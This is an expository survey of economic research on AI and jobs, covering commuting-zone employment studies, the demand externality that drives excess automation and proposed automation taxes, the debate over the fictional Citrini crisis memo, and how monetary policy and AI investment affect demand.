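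Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs: Evidence from US Commuting Zones*, used growth in specialist jobs to track the spread of AI, reasoning that firms need specialists to use it. They estimated each commuting zone's AI adoption from the industries it already had and how fast those industries were adding specialists nationally. Service industries adopted most of the AI, but employment fell in both services and manufacturing.

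Huang (2025) points out in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that the specialist jobs are essentially the government's whole category of computer and mathematical occupations, apart from actuaries. The measure may therefore pick up other kinds of computing. In the model behind it, AI can take over some of the specialists' own work, but this effect is negligible when AI is new. The measure would work badly today because AI now writes a large share of software, so a firm could use much more AI while employing fewer programmers.

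Huang instead used a federal survey that asked businesses whether they used machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition or self-driving vehicles such as warehouse carts. To rule out causes specific to the United States, Huang based part of the analysis on adoption in European industries. The employment rate fell by 1.25 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, and average pay fell by 3% more.

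Manufacturing and low-skill services lost the most jobs. Indirect losses are a plausible explanation because many people in those fields have low AI exposure scores, but AI could also have replaced some of them directly. For example, a self-driving cart can replace a warehouse worker, and voice recognition can replace someone who takes orders by phone. Neither study separates direct losses from indirect ones, so their results can't be used to calculate a ratio like the one for Chinese imports.

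The data in both studies also end during the pandemic, which hurt some local economies much more than others. But each study reports similar results when the data stop in 2019.

As with robots, the national effect could be very different from the local one. Huang built a model that matches the local losses and used it to estimate the national effect of one more firm in every thousand adopting AI. The employment rate changes by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much AI cuts costs. If it cuts costs by 27%, employment rises by 0.14 points and pay by about 1%, although the more exposed areas still do worse than others. With small savings, prices and incomes hardly improve, and the displacement effect is stronger.

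These amounts are hard to believe, because the same model implies that national output grows by 2.3% to 5.5% each time another one in a thousand firms adopts AI. The direction of the effect is more useful than its size. AI that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces is more likely to reduce total employment than AI that is much cheaper.

### How much of this applies to today's AI?

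The ratio of 3.5 from the import study is probably too high for supplier losses from AI. An American factory that lost its customers to a Chinese rival laid off workers and also stopped buying steel, parts and packaging. A firm that automates keeps producing, so it still needs most of its supplies.

Suppose the insurer also spends $60 million a year on services whose volume depends on how many policies it sells, such as damage inspections and printing, and that these suppliers have the same costs and staffing as the office-service firms. The direct loss is 500 jobs in every case.

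| Case | Change in purchases | Supplier jobs lost | Total loss ÷ direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign rival takes half the business | −$40 million | 551 | 2.1 |
| AI replaces the clerks and sales stay the same | −$10 million | 138 | 1.28 |
| AI replaces the clerks and sales grow by 10% | −$4 million | 55 | 1.11 |

If sales grew by more than about 17%, the suppliers would gain jobs. Cleaners and caterers could still lose work while damage inspectors gained it.

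Total losses also depend on where the saved money goes. About two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it, so part of the spending stays in the area. A company that subscribes to an AI service may need little local help, and most of its fee could go to a software firm and its data centers in other states. For the town, this would resemble import competition, because money that used to pay local clerks would leave. Much of that money would still be spent in the United States, which would offset some of the national loss. A country that buys its AI from abroad would have a smaller offset.

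The robot study found that wage income fell in exposed zones while income from other sources did not change noticeably, which suggests that much of the profit went to people elsewhere. AI could have the same effect, making local losses larger than the national loss. The local multipliers described earlier would overstate the national loss for the same reason.

Geography may protect some workers whom AI displaces. Chinese imports and robots did the most damage in places that depended on a few industries. Employment in the car industry explains about two-thirds of the difference in robot exposure between commuting zones. Many office workers with high AI exposure live in large cities with many kinds of employers. A former claims clerk there has more places to apply than a former autoworker in a factory town, and a restaurant that loses the clerk's business has more potential customers to make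 up for it.

That protection is weaker if AI affects many kinds of office work at once. A city with insurers, banks, law firms and advertising agencies looks diverse, but all of them could cut staff in the same few years. Moving would also help less if other large cities were losing the same jobs.

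## Can automation that pays for each firm reduce demand for all of them?

In theory, it can. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all of the savings, but when those workers spend less, most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Economists call this a demand externality. If every firm does the same, all of them can end up with lower profits than if they had automated less. The size of the problem depends on how much the workers cut their spending and on what happens to the money the firms save.

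### Why each firm counts only part of the loss

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem with N identical firms that compete for the same customers. Suppose there are seven firms, a worker costs $50,000 a year, and AI does the same job for $15,000. A firm that replaces the worker saves $35,000. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so is left with $35,000 less. The worker would have spent half of that on the seven firms' products, so their combined sales fall by $17,500. Because the firms share the market equally, the one that automated loses only $2,500 in sales, while its six rivals lose the other $15,000.

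In the model's notation, w is the wage, c is the cost of AI, and s = w − c is the saving per job. The share of income that workers spend in the sector is λ, and the share of lost income that they recover is η. The sales lost for each automated job are then:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Some jobs are harder to automate than others, and firms start with the easiest. When a firm has automated a share α of its jobs, fitting AI into the next one costs kα. The amount of automation follows in three steps:

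1. Automating one more job saves the firm s and costs it ℓ/N in lost sales, so it continues until s − ℓ/N = kα. It therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs.
2. If the firms chose together to maximize their combined profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k.
3. The difference is the excess automation, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

These formulas apply when both shares are between 0 and 1. The excess grows with the number of firms because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it has no excess.

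A firm's own formula does not include the other firms' decisions, because their layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. Its best choice is therefore the same whatever they do, which economists call a dominant strategy. Firms have no reason to automate less even if they all foresee the damage.

### A case in which firms automate twice as much

The numbers above come from a case that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas work through, with c/w = 0.30, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.30. Automating a job then saves 70% of the wage, and the lost sales equal 35% of it. With many firms, each ignores almost all of the loss and automates 0.70w/k of its jobs, while the share that is best for the firms together is 0.35w/k. The table sets k equal to the wage and compares the results with no automation.

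| Number of firms | Share of jobs automated | Change in workers' income | Change in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −24.5% | +$3,060 |
| 2 | 52.5% | −37% | +$2,300 |
| 7 | 65% | −45.5% | +$810 |
| Very many | 70% | −49% | $0 |

In the last row, firms have replaced 70% of their workers but earn exactly what they earned before, because lost sales and integration costs have offset all the savings. Both owners and workers would have been better off if firms had stopped at 35%.

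Profits can also fall below their starting point, most easily when AI is only a little cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs $35,000, saving $15,000 per job, and integration is free. Each of the seven firms gains $12,500 per job by automating, whatever the others do. But if they all automate everything, each loses $2,500 per job, because sales fall by $17,500 for every $15,000 saved.

The model explains why firms might make too many direct job cuts, but it contains no indirect ones. Each firm's output is fixed, so weaker demand lowers only prices and profits. Indirect job losses would follow if firms with falling sales produced less and cut staff, or if their suppliers did.

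### Basic income, profit taxes and an automation tax

A universal basic income would help displaced workers but would not change how much firms automate in this model. Everyone receives the same payment, so a firm's sales rise by the same amount whether or not it replaces another worker. Higher profits might attract new firms, which would increase the excess automation. But payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, raise η, so each layoff destroys less demand.

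A tax on profits also leaves the decision unchanged. A firm stops automating when automating one more job would add nothing to its profit. A 30% tax shrinks the gain from each job before that point but doesn't eliminate it, so the firm stops at the same place. This is exactly true only if the firm can deduct all of its costs, including what it spends on AI.

Sharing profits with workers reduces automation a little, because workers spend part of the money in the sector. But even if the seven firms gave workers all their profits, they would still automate about 61% of jobs, compared with 65% without sharing. An agreement among the firms to automate less would work only if something enforced it, since each firm could earn more by breaking it.

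Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favor a tax on each automated job, equal to the sales that the layoff costs other firms:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With seven firms, a tax of $15,000 cuts the firm's saving from $35,000 to $20,000. The firm also takes into account the $2,500 in sales it would lose itself, so it stops automating at 35%, the level that is best for the firms as a group. If the government spent the revenue on retraining and displaced workers then recovered 60% of their pay, the tax could fall to about $8,600. If those workers ended up earning more than before, each layoff would add to demand, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

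A $15,000 subsidy for every job that a person still does would change the firm's decision by the same amount as the automation tax, so the paper overstates when it calls the tax the only remedy. The government would have to pay for the subsidy, however. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) finds a similar externality in a model of a whole economy and recommends employment subsidies or cuts in labor taxes.

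It would also be hard to tell which jobs AI has replaced. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll and purchasing records. But when a firm buys AI and employs fewer people a year later, the records don't show whether AI replaced the workers or the firm lost customers. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI is hard to define and that companies may move taxed activity elsewhere.

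According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), this year's proposals mostly call for a levy on AI usage, which would be easier to measure. Such a levy is a poor substitute for the tax in the model because it would fall on an architect who uses AI to check drawings as well as on a firm that uses it to replace architects.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The basic model makes four strong assumptions: owners spend none of their profits in the sector, wages stay fixed, each firm's output stays fixed, and there is only one sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the first three and find that some excess automation remains each time. The table shows how much remains with seven firms. The wage row is their own example, and the other rows come from applying their formulas to the same case.

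| Assumption | Share firms automate | Jointly best share | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Owners spend 30% of profits in the sector | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Owners spend 50% of profits in the sector | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Wages fall by 5% of their original level for every 10 points of automation | 44% | 26% | 18 |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of their income | 67% | 50% | 17 |
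| Workers spend 5% of their income in the sector | 69.5% | 66.5% | 3 |

Owners' spending makes little difference, but this is a weak test. The model counts spending out of the firms' own profits but assumes that none of the money they pay for AI and integration returns as spending. Some of that money would pay engineers and consultants, who also buy things. When integration is free, by contrast, the externality disappears once owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profits in the sector, which is half in this case. If ℓ is larger than s, the externality remains even if owners spend all their profits there.

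Falling wages reduce the excess more, because cheaper workers give firms less reason to automate. In the example, pay ends up 22% lower. The jointly best share of 26% also leaves out the savings that firms acting together would count from paying their remaining workers less as automation increases. Including those savings raises the jointly best share to about 36% and cuts the excess to 8 points. A government might reasonably ignore the savings because they come at workers' expense, but they weaken the claim that firms hurt their own profits.

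If AI raises output as well as cutting costs, the excess grows. Each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by producing more, but when they all do, nobody gains market share and prices fall. This result depends on total spending in the sector staying the same as prices fall, which means a price elasticity of demand of 1. If demand were more elastic, lower prices would draw spending from other industries and offset some of the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledge that their measure, which adds up money incomes, understates what people gain when each dollar buys more.

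The assumption of a single sector is the hardest to defend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that it makes their estimates conservative, since laid-off workers cut their spending in every sector. But the case above assumes that workers spend half of their income in the sector that employs them. An insurance clerk might spend 5% on insurance, and the excess among insurers would then be only 3 points (last row of the table). In that case, a $15,000 tax on each automated job would stop a lot of automation that was worth doing.

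The original figure makes more sense if the sector stands for most of the consumer economy. But then the owners, the AI companies and the engineers who install the software are customers too, so it is no longer reasonable to assume that their money is lost to the sector.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models a whole economy in which owners spend and save, and prices adjust until everything produced has a use. The results depend on the scenario:

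- In a pessimistic one, automation cuts long-run consumption by about half. Low-skilled workers lose income, fewer of them move into skilled work, existing equipment becomes obsolete faster, and much of the profit does not reach households.
- In an optimistic one, with larger productivity gains and less displacement, consumption rises by about 18%. Even so, it falls by about 17% among low-skilled people with little wealth.

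The fall in the pessimistic scenario would shrink from about half to 7% if automation made it easier, rather than harder, for people to retrain for skilled work. Bayraktar compares the scenarios with recent US data and places the current economy near the boundary between them.

Prices in the model rule out a shortage of demand, so neither result comes from one. A fall in workers' consumption after automation would therefore not by itself show that the demand externality is at work. In the optimistic scenario, a tax high enough to stop automation would also prevent the 18% gain.

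### When firms follow one another

In other models, a firm's best choice depends on what other firms do. The idea comes from research on poor countries. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, developed Paul Rosenstein-Rodan's argument that many industries could profit by modernizing together even if none could break even by modernizing alone. In one version, each new factory pays wages that its workers spend on other factories' goods, so a country can stay poor because no one wants to build the first factory.

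*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) applies this argument in reverse to a region with many service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all already use AI. Each firm can keep a full team that works with AI or replace part of the team with more AI. A full team does better work, so the firm can charge more and pays a smaller share of each sale in AI fees. But the firm has to pay the team even when business is slow, whereas AI fees rise and fall with the number of client jobs. The firms' wages support local spending, while the AI fees leave the region.

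The following numbers are illustrative. A full team costs $1 million a year, and automation replaces half the team. After AI fees, a firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales if it has a full team and 50 cents if it has half a team. Clients from outside the region spend $800,000 at each firm, and local workers spend 60% of their wages on local services. The firms' owners live elsewhere.

| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
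|---|---|---|
| Sales per firm | $1.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Profit with a full team | $260,000 | −$10,000 |
| Profit with half a team | $200,000 | $50,000 |

Each firm earns the most by doing what the other firms do, whether that is keeping its team or automating. Both situations are stable, although every firm earns over five times as much when they all keep their teams. If they have all automated, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose money, because its sales would be too low to cover the payroll.

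Here, automation causes indirect job losses. When one law office replaces staff with AI, a design studio loses customers and may cut its own team, even if AI has become no better at design. The designers' exposure scores would be the same before and after, so they could not explain the timing of the layoffs. AI eventually takes over the designers' work because the fall in local spending makes the change worthwhile.

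Both situations are stable only if the share of the team that AI replaces, d, falls within a certain range. With fixed wages and owners who live elsewhere, the range is:

m × q / (1 + m × μ) < d < m × q

Here m is the extra share of each sales dollar that a firm keeps when it has a full team (0.4 in the example), q is the ratio of sales to payroll when every firm has a full team (1.4), and μ is the share of wages that workers spend on local services (0.6). The range runs from 45% to 56%. All firms keep their teams below this range and automate above it.

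The range is much narrower if workers spend less of their pay locally. In the earlier example of 1,000 displaced workers, local services lost about one-sixth of the workers' lost income. If μ is one-sixth and the ratio of sales to payroll stays the same, the range is about 53% to 56%. The range also narrows if wages fall when firms automate, or if displaced workers quickly find other jobs and keep spending in the region.

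Local ownership can widen the range, whereas it narrows the range in *The AI Layoff Trap*. When residents own the firms, the money saved on payroll stays in the region as profit. But automated firms send more of each sales dollar to an AI company elsewhere, and every dollar that leaves also reduces later rounds of local spending.

A Midwestern city could fall into Banerjee and Wang's trap even if the United States as a whole did not, because AI fees that leave the city can still be spent elsewhere in the country.

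Two of the model's assumptions favor keeping teams. Customers never benefit from lower prices when firms automate, because firms always charge as much as competition from basic AI services allows. A full team also always earns the firm more on each sale, before payroll. That advantage could shrink as AI gets better at working alone. If m fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the top of the range would drop to 42%. Replacing half the team would then be the only stable outcome, and restoring the teams would require permanent support.

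### Why a temporary transfer could be enough

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms return to excessive automation as soon as the tax ends, because automating is always their best choice. In Banerjee and Wang's model, support can end once enough firms have rebuilt their teams, because spending by those firms' workers then makes the other teams profitable.

Suppose 40% of the firms in the example still have full teams. They earn $98,000 each, compared with $110,000 for automated firms, so more of them will automate when they next reorganize. Now suppose each automated firm has to pay $40,000 into a fund, and the fund pays $60,000 to each firm with a full team. The payments balance because there are three automated firms for every two with teams. Firms with teams now earn $158,000 and automated firms $70,000. Once more than half of the firms have full teams, having one is more profitable than automating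 even without the fund, and if every firm has one, no firm has to pay into it.

Governments already use similar transfers to promote electric cars. In California and China, carmakers that sell too few of them have to buy credits from those that sell more. Chinese carmakers paid one another 10.9 billion yuan for such credits in 2021.

The arithmetic understates how hard it is to rebuild teams, because firms have to find and train new people. If few teams remain, the cost of rebuilding can exceed the benefit, and Banerjee and Wang's best policy is then to let automation continue or to preserve the teams that are left, so acting early is more valuable. A firm that expects its neighbors to cut staff next year may cut its own now, even when most firms still have full teams. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as a full team, which is no easier than deciding which jobs AI has replaced.

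### How to tell whether an economy is in this range

Both papers are theoretical, and neither estimates whether any actual economy has too much automation or two stable outcomes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to be easy to see, and that their paper identifies a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

Researchers could measure most of the quantities that matter:

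| What to measure | Why it matters | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| How much of their lost income displaced workers recover, and how soon | The less they recover, the more sales other firms lose | Payroll records and surveys of displaced workers |
| Where workers, owners and AI companies spend their money | Spending that returns to the affected firms reduces the loss | Card data and company accounts |
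| Savings per automated job, and the cost of integrating AI | Small savings are more likely to leave all firms worse off | Company accounts |
| Sales, payroll and AI fees at similar firms with and without full teams | These show whether both outcomes could be stable | Company accounts and billing data |

The more realistic case in the earlier illustration of 1,000 displaced workers implies that they recover roughly 60% of their lost income. In the table of assumptions above, that cuts the excess from 30 points to 17. The recovery rate could fall if AI displaced many people at once. There is no comparable estimate of how much of firms' payroll savings returns to the businesses that lose customers.

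Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall while firms lay off many workers, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. They propose starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies. But profits also fall during layoffs in an ordinary recession, or when competition forces firms to pass savings on to customers. Customer-support workers also buy a tiny share of what their own employers sell, so a study of that industry might find no effect even if the layoffs were hurting restaurants and shops.

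A better test would follow businesses that have not automated but whose customers work for firms that have. If the externality is large, sales at these businesses should fall after the firms lay off workers, and fall further where those workers take longer to find new jobs. To test Banerjee and Wang's model, researchers could then check whether these businesses replace their own staff with AI after their sales drop, while similar businesses elsewhere, with access to the same AI, keep theirs.

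## Do owners' spending and central banks make up for the lost demand?

They can, but not automatically. When AI moves income from workers to owners, total spending falls unless owners spend or invest enough of their gain, or central banks and governments step in. If spending falls, businesses with no connection to AI lose customers and cut jobs. In February 2026, economists argued about how likely this is after a piece of fiction unsettled the stock market.

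### A fictional crisis and its critics

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini, a financial research firm, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies that lose sales buy more AI to protect their profits. US unemployment reaches 10.2%, share prices fall 38% from their peak, and labor's share of GDP drops from 56% to 46% in four years. Citrini uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy.

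The Dow Jones index fell about 800 points on the Monday after the memo came out. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman writes that the memo may have contributed to the fall.

Critics of the lost-demand argument, including Albrecht (2026) in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, point out that every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone. If a data center does the work of 10,000 people, its owners receive the revenue, spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings fund investment. Prices also fall as services get cheaper to produce, which leaves customers with more to spend.

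Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, concedes that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but notes that they still spend some. The firm argues that a lasting slump would require AI to replace nearly all labor, with very little new investment and no government response. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that the memo has no explicit model, so readers can't tell why its economy crashes. He also thinks policymakers would know how to deal with a crash.

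Krugman agrees that people who lose from AI will spend less, but expects lower prices to let everyone else spend more. If the losers had large debts, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, but Krugman saw no evidence of that in February.

### Output equals income in a slump too

The critics are right that output can't rise while every kind of spending falls. Total output equals total income, and it also equals total spending by consumers, businesses, the government and foreign buyers, minus imports. This objection only partly applies to the memo, because output in its scenario starts to fall in 2027.

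But the identity holds at any level of employment, including during the Great Depression, so it doesn't guarantee that people will buy everything the economy could produce if everyone had a job.

Suppose an economy can produce $100 billion a year. Workers receive $60 billion and spend all of it, owners receive $40 billion and spend half, and businesses invest $20 billion. Automation then cuts the workers' share of income from 60% to 55%.

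| | Before automation | If output stayed the same | Where output settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | $100 billion | $100 billion | $88.9 billion |
| Workers' spending | $60 billion | $55 billion | $48.9 billion |
| Owners' spending | $20 billion | $22.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Investment | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Total spending | $100 billion | $97.5 billion | $88.9 billion |

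In the middle column, firms produce more than they can sell. They cut production and staff, which lowers incomes and spending again, until output has fallen by 11%. Income then equals spending, as the identity requires, but many people are out of work. Owners end up with the same $40 billion they had at the start.

Businesses could have prevented the slump by investing another $2.5 billion, the amount owners would have added to their savings. Albrecht is right that savings can finance investment, but a firm that expects fewer customers has little reason to expand. Normally, extra savings push interest rates down until more firms want to borrow. This works only if rates can fall far enough and the central bank lets them.

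Lower prices help as well, but they take time, and people's debts stay the same in dollars when prices and pay fall.

Workers can also lose out without any shortage of demand. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. Nothing the critics say about accounting rules out a similar pause today.

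### A slump or a boom, depending on the central bank

The example above holds investment fixed and has no interest rate. Fornaro and Wolf include both in the model behind their case for employment subsidies. Workers in the model spend everything they earn. Owners are the richest tenth of the population, and they value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. If the central bank keeps the interest rate (after inflation) where it was, automation leads to a slump in four steps:

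1. AI lets firms give more tasks to machines and software, which raises the owners' share of income. In the main example it goes from 40% to 43%.
2. Consumer spending falls because owners spend less of each dollar than workers do.
3. Firms need more equipment to automate, but they also expect weaker sales. In the model these two effects cancel out, so investment doesn't rise.
4. Firms cut output and jobs until total spending matches what they produce.

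Each firm still gains by automating, as in the previous section's models, because other firms bear most of the resulting loss in sales.

The outcome is very different if the central bank keeps everyone employed. The table shows the long-run changes that follow from Fornaro and Wolf's formulas and the numbers they chose.

| | Interest rate stays fixed | Central bank maintains full employment |
|---|---|---|
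| Output | −7% | +10% |
| Employment | −13% | 0% |
| Workers' total income | −12% | +4.5% |
| Owners' total income | 0% | +18% |

AI takes over the same share of tasks in both columns. In the second column, firms expect customers to keep buying, so they invest, and the new equipment makes the remaining workers more productive. Workers still lose at first, because their share of income drops before most of the productivity gains arrive.

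Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers highly speculative and stress that they are not forecasting a slump. The 10% gain in output lies between estimates of about 1% over a decade and much larger ones. They assume that workers save nothing, which exaggerates the drop in spending, and leave out discoveries that could speed up growth and encourage investment.

Even so, the model casts doubt on Citadel Securities' claim that a lasting slump would require AI to replace nearly all labor. In the model, a shift of three percentage points in income is enough to cause one if policy doesn't respond. The slump column is still an extreme case, because a central bank would be unlikely to leave rates alone while employment fell by 13%.

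The model also contradicts part of the Citrini memo, which argues that rate cuts can't help because an AI agent would still do a $180,000 product manager's work for $200 a month. Lower rates probably won't bring back the manager's job, but they can protect the jobs of builders and restaurant workers who would otherwise lose customers.

### Inflation first, then interest rates near zero

Productivity gains usually hold prices down. According to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), Kevin Warsh, at the time President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, argued that AI therefore gives the Fed room to cut rates without causing inflation. Fornaro and Wolf find that automation can instead push prices up in its early years.

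Automation reduces the demand for labor, so keeping everyone employed may require real pay (pay adjusted for prices) to fall. If it has to fall by 2%, prices must rise about 2% more than wages, because employers rarely cut wages in dollars. Productivity gains push prices down, but they may be too small at first to prevent inflation. In the model, inflation later drops slightly below its starting level as firms install more equipment and productivity rises.

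A central bank in this position must either let some people lose their jobs to keep inflation at its target from the start, or let prices rise faster for a while to protect all the jobs. The economy could then have fast productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation at the same time.

In these early years, firms spend heavily on equipment, so the interest rate needed for full employment rises. Later, the investment boom ends and workers' smaller share of income holds back consumer spending, so the rate has to fall below where it started. It may reach zero before demand recovers, which economists call a liquidity trap.

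The model probably makes a liquidity trap look closer than it is. In the simulation, safe bonds initially pay about 0.5% after inflation, and the central bank can't push that rate below zero. With 2% inflation, a central bank would have more room to cut, because lowering its ordinary interest rate to zero would bring the rate after inflation down to about −2%.

Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) objects more broadly that money the Fed creates will end up in investment, and that a liquidity trap would require miserable prospects for both investment and consumption. This objection is strong against predictions of a trap during an AI boom, but weaker against Fornaro and Wolf, whose trap comes after the boom, when poor sales have given firms little reason to invest.

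### Why an employment subsidy could help

An employment subsidy pays part of each worker's wage. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, it addresses both the early inflation and the later shortage of demand. It lowers employers' costs without cutting workers' pay, so prices don't have to rise as much to keep people employed. Workers also receive a larger share of income, and they spend it.

When the owners' share rises from 40% to 43% of output, wages fall from 60% to 57%. A 5% subsidy brings workers' income back to 60% of output, since 57 / 0.95 = 60. The government pays the difference, 3% of output, by taxing owners. In the United States that would be around $900 billion a year.

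This subsidy raises workers' income and encourages firms to use more of the labor-intensive inputs they still need. It isn't meant to stop firms from automating too much, as other subsidies are, and Fornaro and Wolf assume it is too small to change how many tasks firms automate.

In a slump, the extra spending gives firms a reason to invest, but at full employment it forces the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment and slows the productivity gains that would eventually raise pay. A cut in taxes on labor would have the same effects as a subsidy and might be easier to administer.

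### One interest rate for two kinds of industry

Changing interest rates can be a poor remedy even when total spending hasn't fallen. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) studies an economy in which one sector adopts AI and the other doesn't. All three economists work at the Bank of Canada, but the paper doesn't represent the bank's views.

The AI sector has 30% of the economy's spending and workers. In the short run, prices adjust slowly, wages can't fall and workers can't change sectors. Brault and colleagues consider two kinds of AI, either of which would raise the sector's output by about 2% if everyone there kept a job:

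- Augmentation makes each worker 3% more productive. Prices don't fall enough for sales to keep up, so firms need fewer workers.
- Automation raises the share of tasks that machines do from 30% to 34%. Firms need fewer workers to begin with. They also all want more equipment at once, which makes it more expensive, so prices rise, sales fall and more jobs disappear.

The central bank can bring these jobs back by cutting interest rates, but it can't direct the extra spending to the AI sector. Households spend 70 cents of each additional dollar in the other sector, where everyone already has a job, so prices there go up. With that sector at full employment, lowering the national unemployment rate by one percentage point raises inflation by about two points.

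The table shows how far the central bank has to cut its rate, from a starting point of about 4.2%, to restore full employment.

| Case | Cut for augmentation (percentage points) | Cut for automation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.48 | 3.34 |
| Workers can change sectors freely | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Equipment can move between sectors, but workers can't | 1.06 | 4.09 |
| Prices adjust immediately | 0 | 5.99 |

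In the main case, the policy rate ends up at 2.68% for augmentation and 0.83% for automation.

These figures illustrate how the problem works and are not estimates for Canada or any other country. Brault and colleagues chose the size of the AI shocks instead of measuring it. They also assumed that wages and prices are slow to adjust for only one period, after which spending returns to its earlier level. The results depend heavily on whether workers can move between sectors, since free movement cuts the automation figure by more than two-thirds. The finding that automation is harder to offset than augmentation is more reliable, because it holds in every row of the table.

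Retraining could make the central bank's job easier. But low interest rates could slow workers' moves to other sectors by preserving jobs in a sector that needs fewer workers.

The model includes an indirect job loss that comes through higher interest rates rather than a lost customer or a new competitor. Automation raises prices in the AI sector, so a central bank that wants to keep overall inflation at zero has to raise interest rates, which causes unemployment in the sector without AI. For example, a carpenter could lose work because higher rates stopped a housing project, even though the inflation began with automation in insurance and banking.

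If augmentation spreads to 70% of the economy, falling prices in the AI sector can cancel out rising prices elsewhere. The central bank then sees no overall inflation, even though the two sectors still need interest rates 1.48 percentage points apart.

### How much AI investment and share prices add to demand

By late 2026, AI was supporting US demand because companies were building and equipping data centers, and because people whose shares had gained value were spending more.

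Citadel Securities put AI investment at about $650 billion in February, or 2% of GDP, but it adds much less than that to American demand because many of the chips and computers are imported. Josh Bivens found in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* that spending on data centers, power, computers, software and research added 0.76 percentage points to economic growth in the first half of 2025, about 0.35 points more than in an average year between 2007 and 2019. Even that is an overestimate for the United States because it includes imports, which Bivens thinks could account for a third or more of the equipment.

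A newer comparison points to an even smaller boost from AI investment. EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026) reports that the economist Menzie Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computing equipment and semiconductors. If a dollar of each has a similar effect on the rest of the economy, the two nearly cancel out. Data centers still create work for builders and electricians, but they offset less of the lost spending than readers would expect from the headline figures.

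Share prices seem to matter more. Chinn cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that rising share wealth explains about half of the 2% growth in US consumer spending in 2025. They assume people spend 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. Bivens uses 2 cents, and Fornaro and Wolf assume the richest tenth spends 1 cent per dollar of wealth.

These small differences matter a lot. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 displaced workers cut their spending by $27 million a year. If their employers' annual profits rise by $40 million after taxes and AI costs, and investors value the companies at 25 times profits, the companies' shares become worth $1 billion more.

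| Extra spending per dollar of wealth | Extra spending by shareholders | Share of the workers' lost spending replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $10 million | 37% |
| 2 cents | $20 million | 74% |
| 2.7 cents | $27 million | 100% |

So owners' spending could replace between about a third and all of the lost demand. But this favorable case assumes that investors expect the savings to last, that the shareholders live in the United States, and that other companies keep their value. If the shops and restaurants where the workers used to spend money become less profitable, total share wealth rises by less, and in Fornaro and Wolf's slump the owners' income doesn't rise at all.

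Competition could also force the employers to pass their savings on to customers. Share prices would then rise little, but customers would have more to spend.

### If investment and share prices both fall

Spending from share wealth and investment in AI both depend on expectations of future profits, so they could weaken together. Bivens estimates that American households would lose about $10 trillion if share prices fell from about 40 times company earnings to 30, which is still slightly above the 1989–2019 average. Households would then cut their spending by around $200 billion a year, or 0.65% of GDP. Bivens rounds the combined effect of share wealth and extra AI investment up to nearly 1% of GDP, and says that losing both quickly could come close to causing a recession.

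Chinn's analysis is somewhat more reassuring. If companies bought fewer AI chips, imports would fall too, so American output would fall by less than the companies' spending. Consumer spending had grown by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Chinn expected that a drop in the value of people's shares would, on its own, slow economic growth but not stop it. A sudden fall in AI shares could do more damage, because the uncertainty might lead people and firms to put off spending.

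Debt could make a downturn much worse, as Krugman's exception suggests. Bivens found that companies were still paying for most of their AI investment out of profits at the end of 2025. That would make a crash more like that of 2001, when shareholders lost money but banks were mostly unharmed, than that of 2008. By May 2026, however, Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described a wave of debt-financed investment based on returns that had not yet arrived.

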